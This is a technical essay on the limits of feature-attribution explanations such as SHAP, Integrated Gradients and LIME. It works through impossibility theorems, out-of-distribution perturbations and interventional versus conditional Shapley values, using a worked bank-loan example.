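If the bank gave C only the statement about the model, C might think the limit of 200 was a deliberate policy and assume that the bank had found high earners to be bad borrowers. The warning lets C see that the model had no data on such borrowers.

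## Whether feature scores tell users how the output will change

The bank could also use feature attribution, one of the most common ways of explaining individual predictions, and give A a score for how much income and debt each contributed to the refusal. With the two best-known methods, a high score for income doesn't mean that a higher income would change the result, and a score of zero doesn't mean that changing that feature would make no difference, though people easily read the scores this way. Researchers have proved that using the scores to predict the effect of such changes may be no better than guessing, but they disagree about whether the scores were ever meant for that purpose.

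### How the two best-known methods work

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's earnings according to what each member adds. In 2017 Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee applied them to AI models under the name SHAP. The calculation starts from a baseline, such as the reference applicant, and switches the features to the person's own values one at a time. It records how much the output changes when each feature switches and averages the changes over every possible order. For feature j of a model with p features, the score is:

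φⱼ = Σ_S [ |S|! (p − |S| − 1)! / p! ] × [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ]

The sum covers every set S of features that does not include j. The value v(S) is the model's output when the features in S have the person's values and the rest have baseline values. If the baseline is a dataset, v(S) is the average output over that dataset. The factorial fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S switch before j.

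Integrated Gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan also published in 2017, changes all the features together. It moves in a straight line from the baseline x′ to the person's input x, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies by the total change in the feature:

φⱼ = (xⱼ − x′ⱼ) ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xⱼ(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

Both methods have two properties that make them attractive. **Completeness** means that the scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the person and its (average) output for the baseline. **Linearity** applies to models that simply add up a separate function of each feature, f(x) = f₁(x₁) + … + fₚ(xₚ). It means that each feature's score depends only on its own function. In such a model the two properties together fix every score:

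φⱼ = fⱼ(xⱼ) − average of fⱼ over the baseline

Integrated Gradients is complete only if the model is smooth enough. The loan model isn't, because its gradient is zero except where the output jumps. The method would therefore assign a score of zero to both A's income and A's debt, even though A's output differs from the reference applicant's.

The choice of baseline can change the scores. A has positive scores for refusal when compared with the reference applicant, but both scores are zero when A is compared with B, whom the model also refused. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists other common baselines, including all zeros, the population average and a blurred copy of a picture. Developers also have to decide whether to combine A's income with anyone's debt, which can create unrealistic inputs, or only with debts typical of people on that income. The two choices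 generally give different scores if income and debt are related. Sarpong and Commey conclude that every attribution method relies on assumptions, and they want researchers to report them along with the scores.

### Equal scores that call for different advice

To calculate A's Shapley values, we count a refusal as 1 and an approval as 0, and use the reference applicant as the baseline. This takes four runs of the model. The last column of this table gives the results for a more lenient model, which refuses only if income is below 30 and debt is above 20.

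| Income | Debt | Bank's model | Lenient model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| 50 | 25 | 1 | 0 |
| 25 | 25 | 1 | 1 |

In the bank's model, switching to A's income adds 1 if income switches first and 0 if debt has already switched. Income's score is the average, one half, and debt likewise scores one half. The scores add up to 1, as completeness requires. But either feature was enough for a refusal, so A would still be refused after changing only one of them.

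The lenient model gives A the same two scores. Income adds 0 if it switches first and 1 if it switches second, which also averages to one half. But with this model, either a better income or a smaller debt alone would get A the loan. A can't tell from the scores which model the bank uses, and so can't tell whether one change is enough.

B and C both get a score of 1 for income and 0 for debt, which correctly identifies income as the feature that mattered. But the scores don't show that B needs a higher income and C a lower one.

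A score of zero is hard to interpret even in a model with one feature. Suppose f(x) = x(10 − x), with 0 as the baseline. The output is 0 at both the baseline and x = 10, so under completeness the score at x = 10 must be zero. Integrated Gradients reaches this result by averaging slopes that run from +10 at the baseline to −10 at x = 10. Yet lowering x from 10 to 9 would raise the output from 0 to 9. A positive score can also mislead. At x = 6 the score is 24, but the slope is −2, so raising x further would lower the output.

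Each score correctly compares the input with the baseline, but the user wants to know how the output changes for inputs close to the person's own.

### The proof that scores can be no better than guessing

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) shows that these examples are not isolated cases. It treats the user's question as a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis might be that the output rises as income increases near the applicant's current income, and the alternative that it falls. The user sees only the scores and applies a rule to them, such as "reject the null hypothesis if income has a negative score". The rule can involve chance.

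Two numbers measure how good the rule is. The true-negative rate is the probability of keeping the null hypothesis when it is correct, and the true-positive rate is the probability of rejecting it when the alternative is correct. Both refer to the worst case among all the models the user might be facing. The theorem states that for any complete and linear method, and any rule the user could apply to its scores:

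true-negative rate ≤ 1 − true-positive rate

Someone can reach this limit while ignoring the scores, either by tossing a coin, which gives 0.5 for both rates, or by always rejecting the null hypothesis, which gives rates of 0 and 1.

The theorem depends on two assumptions. First, the baseline, which can be the training data, must include at least one value outside the range the user is asking about. Second, the class of possible models must include models that show each of the two behaviors the user is considering within that range and follow straight lines outside it. Neural networks of moderate size generally meet this second condition, because a common type of network computes functions made of straight pieces. Linear models don't meet it, and for them the scores do reveal how the output changes.

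Three possible models that give B an approval score based on income show how the proof works. The baseline is a single applicant with an income of 50. The formula for additive models gives B an attribution score equal to the model's output at an income of 28 minus its output at 50.

| Model | Change in output per extra thousand, near 28 | Output at 28 | Output at 50 | Score for income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
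| 1 | +0.01 | 0.3 | 0.7 | −0.4 |
| 2 | −0.01 | 0.3 | 0.7 | −0.4 |
| 3 | +0.01 | 0.3 | 0.1 | +0.2 |

The right advice about a small raise is opposite for the first two models, but their scores are the same. Any rule the user applies to the score therefore rejects the null hypothesis with the same probability, h, for both. The true-negative rate is then at most 1 − h and the true-positive rate at most h, so their sum is at most 1. The third model behaves exactly like the first near B's income, but its score has the opposite sign.

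Bilodeau and colleagues prove that such models exist for every possible score and every pair of behaviours. They keep the model unchanged near the person's input and adjust it further away until the baseline average produces the desired score. Making the user's range smaller doesn't help, since the baseline still affects the score. The gradient, which uses no baseline, always gives the right answer for small enough changes.

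The theorem applies directly to advice for applicants, which requires knowing whether raising or lowering a feature would help. It also applies to the search for spurious features, which a model should ignore. For example, a hospital might want to know whether an X-ray classifier relies on a watermark. By the theorem, a score near zero for the watermark does not guarantee that changing it would leave the output unchanged.

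Researchers do draw such conclusions. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials, which concluded from near-zero Shapley values that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the comparison of patients' survival. The theorem shows that the scores alone could not establish this conclusion, though it may still be true.

A worst-case theorem does not show how often the scores mislead, so Bilodeau and colleagues also calculated an average for a very simple class of models, f(x) = axⁿ − x, where n is fixed and a is a random number from a bell curve centred on zero. Suppose n is 2, the baseline consists of −0.8 and 0.8 in equal shares, and the input is 1. The slope there is 2a − 1 and the score is 0.36a − 1. If a is 1, the output is rising but the score is −0.64. The slope and the score have opposite signs whenever a is between 0.5 and about 2.8, which happens about 31% of the time.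 Bilodeau and colleagues prove that under conditions like these, the score has the wrong sign for at least a quarter of the models.

### Tests on eight datasets

Models trained in practice might be better behaved than the theorem allows for, so Bilodeau and colleagues ran tests on five datasets of tables and three of images. The tables covered the origin of wines, credit approvals, chess endings, proteins in bacteria and the age of abalone, and the images showed handwritten digits, clothing and everyday objects. For each dataset, they trained ten neural networks from different random seeds and chose 20 test examples. To measure how the output actually changed, they altered one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range in either direction and ran the network on 20 altered copies.

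The researchers used the scores to answer two questions: whether the output was higher on average when the feature went up than when it went down, and whether the feature made the output vary unusually strongly. They tried 40 thresholds for turning scores into answers and compared the resulting true-positive and false-positive rates.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every test. Integrated Gradients generally worked better with a baseline that set every feature to its minimum than with one that set every feature to zero, but nobody could have known this in advance. Gradients did much better than guessing on some of the tables. So did SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over slightly altered copies of the input, and LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the network's behaviour near the input. Bilodeau and colleagues suspect that networks trained on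 tables are often simple enough for a local slope to be informative over a wider range.

On images, every method was close to guessing. This is weaker evidence against the methods than the results for tables, because the test treated each pixel as a feature, and a single pixel usually has little effect on an image classifier. People who look at a map of scores for a photograph are normally interested in whole regions. The results for tables don't have this problem and are closer to a loan applicant's situation, so they are stronger evidence against SHAP and Integrated Gradients.

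### Running the model instead

If the question is how the output changes near a certain input, someone with access to the model can change the input and look. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this works for finding spurious features, provided that the output can't change faster than some known rate L. The user samples n inputs in which the feature differs from its current value by up to δ. If the feature has no effect, the test never reports one. If the feature can change the output by at least ε, the probability of detecting this is:

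true-positive rate = 1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

Suppose L is 1 and the user wants to detect a change of ε = 0.01 in the output when the feature changes by up to δ = 0.05. Then 2ε/(Lδ) is 0.4, and by this formula five runs of the model give a true-positive rate of about 92%.

The number of runs needed rises steeply when several features might matter only in combination. For a watermark of ten pixels, with the same values, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a true-positive rate above 90% takes roughly 20,000 runs. A random input has to fall in the right range for all ten pixels at once, and the chance of that is 0.4¹⁰, or about one in 10,000. With hundreds of pixels, this kind of search is impractical unless the user knows more about the model.

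Computing feature scores can take even more than twenty thousand runs of the model. In the tests on tabular data, the researchers estimated SHAP from 500 samples of feature subsets and 100 baseline inputs, which can mean 50,000 runs to explain one person's prediction. For the loan model, 291 runs would cover every whole-number income from 10 to 300 at B's debt and reveal both limits. Applicants usually can't run the model themselves, so the bank would have to do it and tell them the result.

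### Why stable scores can't always guide action

One might hope that a better attribution method would avoid these problems, since the theorem covers only methods that are complete and linear. A second theorem limits every method that gives each person a single set of scores. Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022), in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, consider two things that people want from such scores:

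- **A guide to action.** If the person can get the desired result by changing the input within some limit, the scores should point towards a change that works.
- **Stability.** A small difference between two people's inputs should not make a large difference to their scores. Otherwise, two nearly identical applicants could get contradictory advice.

Fokkema and colleagues prove that for some models no method can provide both. Suppose the bank adds a hardship scheme that approves incomes of 10 or less. Among applicants with small debts and incomes up to 200, the bank now refuses only those with incomes between 10 and 30. If applicants can change their income by up to 12, someone earning 15 can reach 10 but not 30, so their score must be negative, meaning "lower your income". Someone earning 25 can reach only 30, so their score must be positive.

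As income rises gradually from 15 to 25, a stable score can't jump from negative to positive, so it must be zero somewhere in between. The applicant with that income could still get the loan, because everyone in this range can reach either 10 or 30, but a score of zero doesn't indicate whether to raise or lower income. The score can avoid zero only by jumping. Fokkema and colleagues show that this conflict arises even without abrupt thresholds, for example with f(x) = x² when the user wants to increase the output.

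Counterfactual explanations have the same conflict. If the bank always reports the nearest approved income, it reports 10 to an applicant earning 19 and 30 to an applicant earning 21. Both pieces of advice work, but the explanation is unstable at 20.

Fokkema and colleagues show how existing methods can fail, using the example of a program that checks passport-style photographs. The program accepts a photograph if the person and the background differ enough in average brightness. One rejected picture would have been accepted with a darker background. But the gradient-based methods and one version of LIME gave every pixel a score of zero, SHAP gave them all a tiny negative score, and another version of LIME gave them all a large positive one. None of these scores would have helped, because making every pixel brighter or darker by the same amount doesn't change the contrast.

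When the two aims conflict, Fokkema and colleagues would give up stability, since the advice is meant to help people change the outcome. They also suggest offering several options, so that everyone with an income near 20 would hear about both 10 and 30. For some models, the aims don't conflict. In the original loan model, the approved inputs form a rectangle, with incomes from 30 to 200 and debts up to 20, and every refused applicant has exactly one nearest point in it. A's nearest point is an income of 30 and a debt of 20, and someone with almost the same income and debt as A would get almost the same advice. The two aims are compatible whenever the approved inputs form a convex set, meaning that a straight line between any two of them never leaves the set.

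### The defenders' replies

Both theorems establish that attribution can fail on some models, and defenders can fairly reply that a bank's model may not be one of them. That reply is weaker against the experiments, where SHAP performed close to chance on networks trained in the ordinary way. Defenders would have a stronger reply if they specified which models the scores do work for.

Enouen and Liu (2025), in *InstaSHAP*, connect SHAP to additive models, which add up a separate curve for each feature. They prove that SHAP recovers a model's behaviour in full if the features don't interact, and that it obscures any interactions there are. This suggests a practical check. If an additive model can match the accuracy of the original model on the same data, SHAP can generally be trusted there, and if it falls well short, users should be wary. In their own experiments, it often fell short:

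| Task | Measure | Additive model | Unrestricted network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting bicycle rentals | Error | 17.4% | 6.6% |
| Identifying the trees in a forest area | Accuracy | 72.4% | 80.4% |
| Identifying bird species in photographs | Accuracy | 33.2% | 65.0% |

People who rent bicycles, for example, ride at different times on workdays and weekends, so the effect of the hour depends on the kind of day, and a separate curve for the hour can't capture that. The loan model would also fail the check, because the effect of income depends on debt.

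Even when a model passes the check, a single score may not predict how the output will change. The function x(10 − x) has only one feature and therefore no interactions, but at x = 10 its score is zero while its slope is −10. Enouen and Liu accept this, but argue that a SHAP score gives the height of a curve at one point, so tests that treat it as a slope are "ill-posed". They say that someone who wants the slope should calculate the scores for many values of the feature and look at the whole curve. They add that the questions Bilodeau and colleagues pose then become easy, and that this doesn't contradict the theorem, which concerns a single score at a single input.

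This defence is little help to an applicant, who would normally get only one set of scores. Calculating a curve of scores also takes many runs of the model for each point, while plotting the model's own output takes one. And if features interact, the curve for a single feature can mislead. As A's income rises from 25 to 50, the income score for refusal falls from one half to zero, which looks like progress, but the debt score rises from one half to one and the model still refuses.

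Another defence is that the scores divide credit for an output that has already happened and are not meant as forecasts. Sarpong and Commey distinguish this kind of attribution from the effect of intervening on a feature, and consider confusing the two a major source of misinterpretation. On this view, it is reasonable to give A's income and debt half the credit each, because they contributed equally to the refusal. The defence works as long as nobody uses the scores to decide what to change.

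Some critics think that SHAP can go wrong even at dividing credit. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) presents models in which the only feature relevant to a prediction gets a score of zero. A small invented model shows how this can happen. It has two features, each either 0 or 1, and all four combinations are equally common in the data that serve as the baseline:

| First feature | Second feature | Output |
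|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 4 |

For the input in the top row, the first feature being 1 is enough to make the output 1, whatever the second feature is. But the average output is 1.5 when we know neither feature, 1 when we know only the first, and 0.5 when we know only the second. The first feature's score is therefore ½(1 − 1.5) + ½(1 − 0.5) = 0, while the second feature scores −0.5. SHAP divides the difference between the output and the average over the baseline, and the second feature does affect that average, but few people who ask which feature was responsible for an output have that in mind.

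### Which scores carry information

The most recent work looks less for faults in particular methods and more for the conditions under which any explanation is informative. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, which they revised in November 2026, set a deliberately low standard. Suppose a user knows what type of model the bank uses and what it decided in one case. An explanation is informative if it rules out some pattern of decisions on other cases that the user could not already rule out. By this standard, several popular kinds of explanation can fail:

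| Explanation | Not informative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP scores | decision trees of any depth | trees of limited depth |
| Gradient | differentiable functions in general | functions whose slope is limited and changes only gradually |
| Some altered input with a different output | trees of any depth | trees of limited depth |
| The nearest such input, guaranteed | | trees of any depth |

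A decision tree applies a series of tests to the features, and its depth is the largest number of tests it can apply before giving an answer. A tree of unlimited depth can make an exception for any tiny group of inputs, so the bank could always have a model with the same SHAP scores for A and different decisions for any finite list of other applicants. Getting explanations for any finite number of additional people doesn't help.

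These results narrow the gap between attribution and the alternatives. As White and d'Avila Garcez objected, one altered case doesn't show how the model treats other inputs. The case is much more useful if the bank guarantees that it is the nearest approved input, because B then knows that the model rejects everything closer. Programs that search for altered inputs usually can't guarantee this. The gradient, which did well in the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues, also doesn't show how the model treats other inputs unless the user knows that the slope changes slowly.

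Günther and colleagues think explanations of these kinds still have uses. Developers can use them to look for bugs or explore data, where an occasional wrong conclusion does little harm. Wrong conclusions matter more in high-stakes settings, where people expect to be able to rely on what they infer. The standard is strict in that it counts only what the user can rule out with certainty. Explanations might still make some models much more probable than others, a possibility that Günther and colleagues leave for future research.

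Retraining a model can also change its feature scores. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) examines models with strongly correlated features, such as income and the ratio of debt to income. A trained model may rely on either feature, so two equally accurate models may rank them in opposite orders. The paper's survey of 77 public datasets found unstable scores in 68% of them. The paper proposes averaging the scores over at least 25 separately trained models, which can produce a tie between two features that carry the same information.

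Averaging makes sense for a researcher who wants to know which features matter in the data. It is less suitable for A, whose application was rejected by one particular model. The average might give income and debt equal scores even if that model used only one of them. Caraker and colleagues themselves note that SHAP correctly calculates the Shapley values of each model.

Günther and colleagues recommend giving users further facts along with an explanation, such as how complex the model is. The bank could tell A that its model is a decision tree that applies at most three tests: whether income is below 30, whether debt is above 20 and whether income is above 200. If the bank gave only the number of tests, A's scores would be informative in the formal sense, but A would still have to work out what follows from them, and Günther and colleagues do not say how a user could do that. If the bank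 also said what the tests are, A would know the rule and would not need the scores.

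## Whether explanations may be built from unrealistic inputs

SHAP scored A's income and debt by running the bank's model on four applicants, two of them made up by combining A's values with the reference applicant's. This did little harm, because an applicant with an income of 50 and a debt of 25 could easily exist. But many explanation methods alter an input and rerun the model, and the altered inputs are often unlike anything in the training data. An explanation of an ordinary prediction may then partly describe how the model behaves on OOD inputs.

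Programs that explain predictions may test a model on unrealistic inputs, such as sentences broken by deleted words or photographs with whole regions blacked out. Changing one feature alone can also make an input unrealistic when features are related. *Gaussian perturbation interpretability for regression techniques to understand retrieval black-boxes* (2026) gives the example of models that infer an atmosphere's composition from its spectrum. A very high value at a wavelength of 4.3 micrometres occurs only in atmospheres dominated by carbon dioxide, which also have high values at 4.2 and 4.4. If a program raises only the value at 4.3, it creates a spectrum that no atmosphere could produce, and the model's response to it is unstable.

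Unrealistic inputs can also distort an explanation of B's refusal. Suppose a program "removes" B's income of 28 by replacing it with 250. The bank's model refuses at both incomes, so income seems not to matter, although it is the only reason for the refusal. If the bank had used the otherwise identical model without the rule about incomes above 200, that model would have approved at 250, and the program would have reported that income made all the difference. The two models treat B and every familiar applicant alike, but the program explains their refusals of B in opposite ways because of a rule that has never affected anyone like B.

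### Explanations that depend on the random seed

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, try to identify what is wrong with building explanations from unrealistic inputs. Other researchers had objected that if a model does worse after some words are removed, we can't tell whether the cause is the lost information or the strangeness of the new input. Hase and colleagues don't find this convincing for a single trained model, because the change to the input clearly caused the change in the output. A model trained on such inputs might have responded differently, but it would be a different model.

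Hase and colleagues' own objection is about "socially misaligned" explanations, which convey a different kind of information from the kind people expect. Someone who hears that a word was "important" expects this to reflect what the model learned from its training data, and not to depend on the random seed or the developer's choice of network and settings.

They illustrate this with BERT, a language model with a special mask token that stands for a hidden word. Suppose someone trains BERT to classify single words as positive or negative, using a sentiment dictionary. To explain the output for "wonderful", a program replaces the word with the mask token and measures how far the model's confidence falls. The input is now only a mask token, which never appeared in the dictionary, so the model's answer depends largely on its design and its random starting values.

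Suppose two copies of the model, trained from different seeds, both give "wonderful" a 0.95 probability of being positive, but one gives the mask token 0.5 and the other gives it 0.9. The word's importance is then 0.45 for the first copy and 0.05 for the second, even if both copies score every word in the dictionary the same.

Masking a few words is less extreme in longer texts, since some real words remain. But the worry is realistic, because D'Amour and colleagues trained fifty image classifiers that differed considerably on pixelated photographs.

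### Five ways to remove a word

The problem also affects how researchers score explanations. Two common scores for text compare the model's confidence in its original answer before and after some words are removed:

sufficiency = f(full text) − f(only the important words)

comprehensiveness = f(full text) − f(text without the important words)

A good explanation has a low sufficiency score, because the important words alone keep the model confident, and a high comprehensiveness score, because the model loses confidence without them. Both scores depend on what "removed" means. Hase and colleagues compared five methods:

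- replacing each removed word with the mask token;
- changing the attention mask, a setting that makes the model ignore the removed words while the others keep their positions;
- deleting the words and closing the gaps;
- replacing the numbers that represent each removed word with zeros;
- filling the gaps with plausible words from a language model and averaging the outputs over several fillings.

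They trained ten copies each of BERT and a related model, RoBERTa, on two standard tasks, then removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the words at random. They treated accuracy on the altered texts as a sign of how familiar those texts were to the model. The mask token and the attention mask gave the highest accuracy. The better of the two beat the third-best method by up to 1.6 points for one model and task, and by up to 5.5 for another. Zeros scored up to 10.5 points below the mask token, and the plausible fillings regularly scored more than 10 points below the best method.

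The result for plausible fillings is surprising, because they look the most like real text. One possible reason is that new words can change the meaning. If a program fills the gap in "the film was ___" with "terrible", the original answer may no longer be right, so a drop in accuracy doesn't show that the text was unfamiliar. Accuracy is therefore only a rough measure of how far an altered text is from the training data.

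### Training on altered inputs, and what followed

Hase and colleagues propose making the altered inputs familiar to the model. During training, the model receives each text twice, once in full and once with between 50% and 95% of its words removed, and has to give the same answer both times. Accuracy on ordinary texts fell by 0.7 points on average across six datasets, but accuracy on altered texts improved by up to 22.9 points, and the differences between removal methods almost disappeared. Hase and colleagues don't claim that this removes all influence of the random seed.

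They then compared eight ways of finding the important words, allowing each about 1,000 runs of the model per text. One was random search, which tries random selections of words and keeps the one with the best score. Random search beat the attribution method LIME on sufficiency in nine of ten comparisons. Only Parallel Local Search, a method they introduced, consistently beat random search. It starts from ten random selections, makes small changes to each, and keeps the changes that improve the score. Its largest gain over random search was 17 points, on comprehensiveness.

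Explanations often scored worse for the models trained on altered inputs. With random search, comprehensiveness was up to 24 points lower. Hase and colleagues think this is because strange inputs can easily push an ordinary model's confidence to 0 or 1, which makes a good score easier to get. If so, the ordinary models' scores partly reflected their reaction to strange inputs rather than the quality of the explanations. Training on altered inputs doesn't remove every oddity. On a dataset about clinical trials, the best selections of words made both kinds of model about 20 points more confident than the full text did.

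These numbers date from 2021 and concern models that are small by current standards. Retraining is harder for larger models, and it doesn't help to explain a decision that an existing model has already made. Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025), in *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration*, correct a model's confidence without changing the model itself. A model is well calibrated if, for example, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. They found that the confidence of common classifiers was often badly wrong on altered inputs. The usual correction, tuned on unaltered inputs, could make this worse. For one vision transformer, it raised the largest calibration error from 0.262 to 0.306.

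Their method, ReCalX, divides the model's raw scores by a number called a temperature before converting them to probabilities. A higher temperature makes the model less confident. ReCalX learns separate temperatures for inputs with few, some or many features removed. This reduced the largest error by more than 80% for every image classifier they tested, and by between 7% and 92% for models that use tables. The explanations also improved. On an electricity dataset, the researchers removed the three features that the explanations ranked highest and retrained the model. Its loss rose by 33% with the corrected explanations and by 24% with the original ones.

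ReCalX would fix the mask-token example if half the words in the dictionary were positive. It would bring both copies' probability for the mask token to about 0.5, so "wonderful" would have roughly the same importance in each. But a temperature can't change which answer has the higher probability. If only 30% of the words were positive, a copy that started above 0.5 could be brought down to 0.5 but never to 0.3, so some of the seed's influence would remain.

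### True to the model or true to the data

The argument from expectations assumes that people want to know what a model has learned. But someone inspecting the bank's model may want to know everything it does, including what it does by accident. Researchers have debated this most thoroughly for Shapley values. The two sides take their names from the title of *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020).

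The Shapley formula needs a value v(S) for the model's output when only the features in a set S are known. There are two common ways to fill in the others:

interventional: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)]

conditional: v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]

The interventional version takes the missing values from randomly chosen people in the data, while the conditional version takes them only from people who share the known values. The two versions give the same result when features are independent.

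Suppose a different bank records whether applicants have a job and whether they have sent in a payslip, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. In its data, half the applicants have both and half have neither. One possible model looks only at the job, and another only at the payslip:

| Job | Payslip | Share of the data | Job model | Payslip model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | half | refuse (0) | refuse (0) |
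| 1 | 1 | half | approve (1) | approve (1) |
| 1 | 0 | none | approve (1) | refuse (0) |
| 0 | 1 | none | refuse (0) | approve (1) |

An applicant with a job and a payslip gets these scores for approval:

| Version | Job model: job | Job model: payslip | Payslip model: job | Payslip model: payslip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Conditional | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

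The average output in the data is 0.5. In the conditional version, learning either feature's value tells us the other's, so the expected output rises to 1 after the first feature. Whichever feature comes first gets the whole 0.5 increase, and averaging over the two orders gives each feature 0.25.

The conditional scores are wrong about the model, since they credit the payslip even when the model ignores it. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, use an abstract version of the job model to argue for interventional values. They distinguish an applicant's real features from the numbers entered into the program. Having a job and having a payslip go together in life, but entering a 1 for the job doesn't change the number entered for the payslip. The entered numbers cause the output, and we find the effect of one of them by setting it while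 the others keep their usual distribution. Woodward uses the same idea of an intervention. Lundberg and Lee had defined SHAP with conditional values and approximated them with interventional ones. Janzing and colleagues thought the approximation was right and the definition wrong.

The interventional scores have the opposite fault, because they are reversed between two models that agree about every applicant in the data. The whole difference comes from the two rows that never occur there. Training gives no reason to prefer either model, so a random seed could decide which feature gets the credit. But those rows may occur later. If someone with a new job applies before the first payslip arrives, the job model approves and the payslip model refuses, and only the interventional scores hint at this.

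Chen and colleagues think each version is right for some purposes. They trained a model of loan defaults and let imaginary applicants change their highest-ranked features, one at a time, to the average value. The predicted risk fell much faster when applicants followed the interventional ranking. In a second test, they took measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. The conditional ranking found more of the 40 genes, because it spread credit to related genes that the model had left out.

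The loan test was bound to favour interventional values. Chen and colleagues used a linear model, for which a feature's interventional value is exactly the change in the output when that feature moves to its average. A linear model also responds to a feature in the same way everywhere, so it can't behave strangely only on unrealistic inputs. In the gene test, they got similar results by computing interventional values for a type of model that itself spreads weight over related genes. Fitting that model took seconds, while calculating conditional values took six hours.

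Chen and colleagues also trained a model to predict deaths from four features, which did not include body mass index. Conditional values still gave body mass index some credit, because it is correlated with features that the model did use. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) describes how some researchers welcome credit for indirect influence, while others find it paradoxical for an unused feature to receive any. Such credit could be useful to someone who suspects that a model discriminates through other features, as when a postcode stands in for race. But it would be wrong to read the credit as meaning that changing the unused feature's value would change the model's prediction.

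How much impossible inputs matter can also depend on the purpose of the explanation. *Rational Shapley Values* (2021) gives the example of teenage grandmothers. Such cases may do no harm if the aim is only to find the boundary between a model's two outputs, and regulators may want to know how a model in use handles them. Conditional Shapley values suit questions about the whole system, including the data, where it would be unfair to blame a model for failing on people who don't exist.

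Practitioners haven't settled on either version. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes conditional values as standard, but *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) reports that recent releases of widely used SHAP software use interventional values by default. Conditional values are harder to compute because a program has to estimate the unknown distribution of the missing features. Errors in that estimate carry over into the scores.

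People who use the scores may not notice the difference, or may prefer the less realistic version. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) showed eight versions of Shapley values to 37 participants, including professional fraud analysts, over 3,735 case reviews. No version reliably made their decisions more accurate. The version participants rated clearest draws each missing feature separately and so ignores all relations between them. Conditional values raised the odds of a more confident decision by 58% compared with no explanation, but did not make decisions better.

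For an applicant who asks about one bank's model, interventional values seem the better choice, since they at least are always zero for a feature that the model ignores. Their weakness is that they average over unrealistic inputs, so nobody who reads a SHAP score can tell how much of it comes from applicants who couldn't exist. A counterfactual explanation shows the altered input, so C can see that it involves a pay cut of 50 and judge it accordingly.

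### Partial dependence and shuffled features

Partial dependence plots, which show a model's average output as one feature varies, also use interventional averages. If only people with incomes above 100 have debts above 30 in the bank's data, the plot's value at an income of 20 would still include runs with debts of 38. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, make the same criticism of permutation importance, which shuffles one feature's values among the cases and measures how much worse the predictions get. If a model uses both sex and pregnancy, shuffling pregnancy tests it on pregnant men as often as on pregnant women.

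They tested the effect on simulated data, where they knew the right answer. The outcome was a weighted sum of ten features plus a little noise. The first five had equal weights, and in some runs the first two had a correlation of 0.9. When all the features were independent, linear models, neural networks and random forests ranked them correctly. When the first two were correlated, the networks and forests ranked them above the other three with the same weight, and often above a feature with a larger weight. The linear models still ranked the features correctly. More data removed the error when the correlation was weak, but only reduced it when the correlation was strong.

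In a smaller example, the outcome depends only on the first of two correlated features, and a random forest is trained on 200 cases. The forest averages many decision trees, each of which predicts the average outcome of the training cases in the same region as the input. Almost no training case combines a high first feature with a low second one. For such an input, some trees use cases where both features are high, and others use cases where both are low. Shuffling the second feature creates inputs like this, so the forest's predictions change a good deal and the feature looks important, although it has no effect on the outcome.

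The score is wrong about the outcome, since the second feature is irrelevant to it, but it correctly shows that the forest responds to that feature when the two features don't follow their usual relationship. The score should therefore worry someone who wants to learn about the world. Anyone who might give the forest such an input should worry about how the forest responds.

Hooker and Mentch recommend removing the feature and retraining the model, shuffling the feature only in ways that preserve its relation to the other features, or fitting a simpler model that imitates the original. Retraining avoids unrealistic inputs, but it describes a new model, not the one that refused A. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026) advises clinical researchers against using partial dependence plots with highly correlated features, and *TRIP* (2025) offers a statistical test for importance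 scores that extrapolation has distorted.

Researchers can also score such explanations without creating unrealistic inputs. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, add up an explanation's curves, one for each feature, and check how well the sum reproduces the model's outputs on real cases that were not used to produce the explanation. They prove that partial dependence curves give the best possible sum of this kind when the features are independent. On 13 real datasets, where features are usually related, SHAP did better.

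To make the comparison, Selbæk and Hammer turned SHAP scores into curves by averaging the scores of cases with similar values of a feature. These averages can include the effects of related features. That helps predict the outputs for real people, whose features vary together, but it could mislead an applicant who changes one feature and keeps the rest the same.

### Altered inputs that mislead

An altered input can be unrealistic in ways people cannot see. Image classifiers often fail after changes that look minor to people, and researchers call the altered pictures adversarial examples. Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) found in *Rethinking Robustness* that even random noise can cause these failures. When they added noise between −0.05 and 0.05 to a picture, the classifier mislabelled about half of the noisy copies. With noise up to 0.06, it mislabelled 85%.

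A search for the nearest input with a different output will easily find such pictures. They fit the definition of a counterfactual explanation, because the model would have output "dog" instead of "cat" if thousands of pixels had been very slightly different. But a reader would expect the change to show why the model classified the picture as a cat, and a faint speckle doesn't show that. Requiring the altered picture to be plausible helps only if the program can recognise an implausible one, and the noisy copy looks fine to the eye. The same picture is useful to a developer as evidence that the classifier is fragile.

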